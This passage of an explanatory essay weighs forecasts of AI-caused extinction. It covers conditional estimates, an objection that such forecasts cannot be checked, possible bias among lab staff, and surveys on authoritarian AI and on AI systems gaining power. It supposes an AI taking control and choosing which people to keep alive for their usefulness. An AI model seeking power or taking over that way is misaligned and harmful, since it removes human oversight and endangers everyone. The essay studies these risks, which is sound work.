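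Williams's 70% is also conditional, because it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of either happening, his overall figure would be at least 35%, and higher if those measures left some danger. He may think they are much less likely than that.

Forecasts can also depend on unstated conditions. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low estimates would then be a poor argument against regulation, because the forecasters were already assuming it would happen.

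If the researchers' median of 10% referred entirely to AI takeovers, and Greenblatt's guess of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is right, the chance of extinction would be 2.5%. The other 7.5% would be takeovers that at least some people survived, and in those an AI could keep people for their usefulness. This split depends on Greenblatt's guess, and some researchers surely had a slow loss of influence in mind, rather than a takeover, when they answered.

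### Whether such numbers mean anything

Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that no observation could prove claims of extinction wrong applies especially to probabilities. Suppose an optimist gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and a pessimist gives it 10%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check their forecasts. If people are still alive in 2100, the optimist will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the pessimist 90%, so survival would favour the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

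Forecasters can partly meet this objection by predicting nearer events. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and anyone will be able to check whether that happens. Whether an event counts can still depend on the question's wording. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the company had already released them. A forecaster who is right about governments and cyberattacks may also still be wrong about extinction, which depends on what an AI would want after taking control.

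Optimists also object to the content of the forecasts. Some told the Los Angeles Times that most predicted disasters, from the population explosion to the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people noticed the problems and fixed them. This record is decent evidence about dangers that build up visibly. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix anything. Also, anyone alive to look at the record will find that humanity has survived so far, however great the danger was.

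Cynics suspect that large AI companies stress the danger to attract rules that would burden new competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But her employer's interests could bias her estimate in either direction, because a company can also lose customers and invite bans when its own staff say its product may kill everyone.

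In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. Both studies can be accurate, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos or job losses.

### Fear of rulers, and the question about usefulness

None of the survey researchers asked whether an AI, or the people who commanded one, would keep some people alive because they were useful and let the rest die. Their closest questions were about the actors who might do this.

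In the December 2024 survey, around 70% of respondents thought that authoritarian governments' use of AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share said this of growing inequality. Fewer, 46%, said it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace and colleagues warned about the earlier version of this question that a scenario can seem worrying because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't separate the two. In 2023 they also asked researchers how likely some advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median researcher gave every trait at least an even chance except taking action to gain power.

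The 2026 expert panel gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. According to IDM, the centralisation of power was one of five risks in the study of 24 that experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even after cost-effective countermeasures.

These answers are about who might hold power, which doesn't determine who would live, since a dictator with obedient AI might feed everyone. A survey could come closer to measuring who would live or die by asking how likely an AI or a small group is to gain the power to decide who lives, what share of people would be dead ten years after that happened, and how well a person's work would predict whether they were among the dead.
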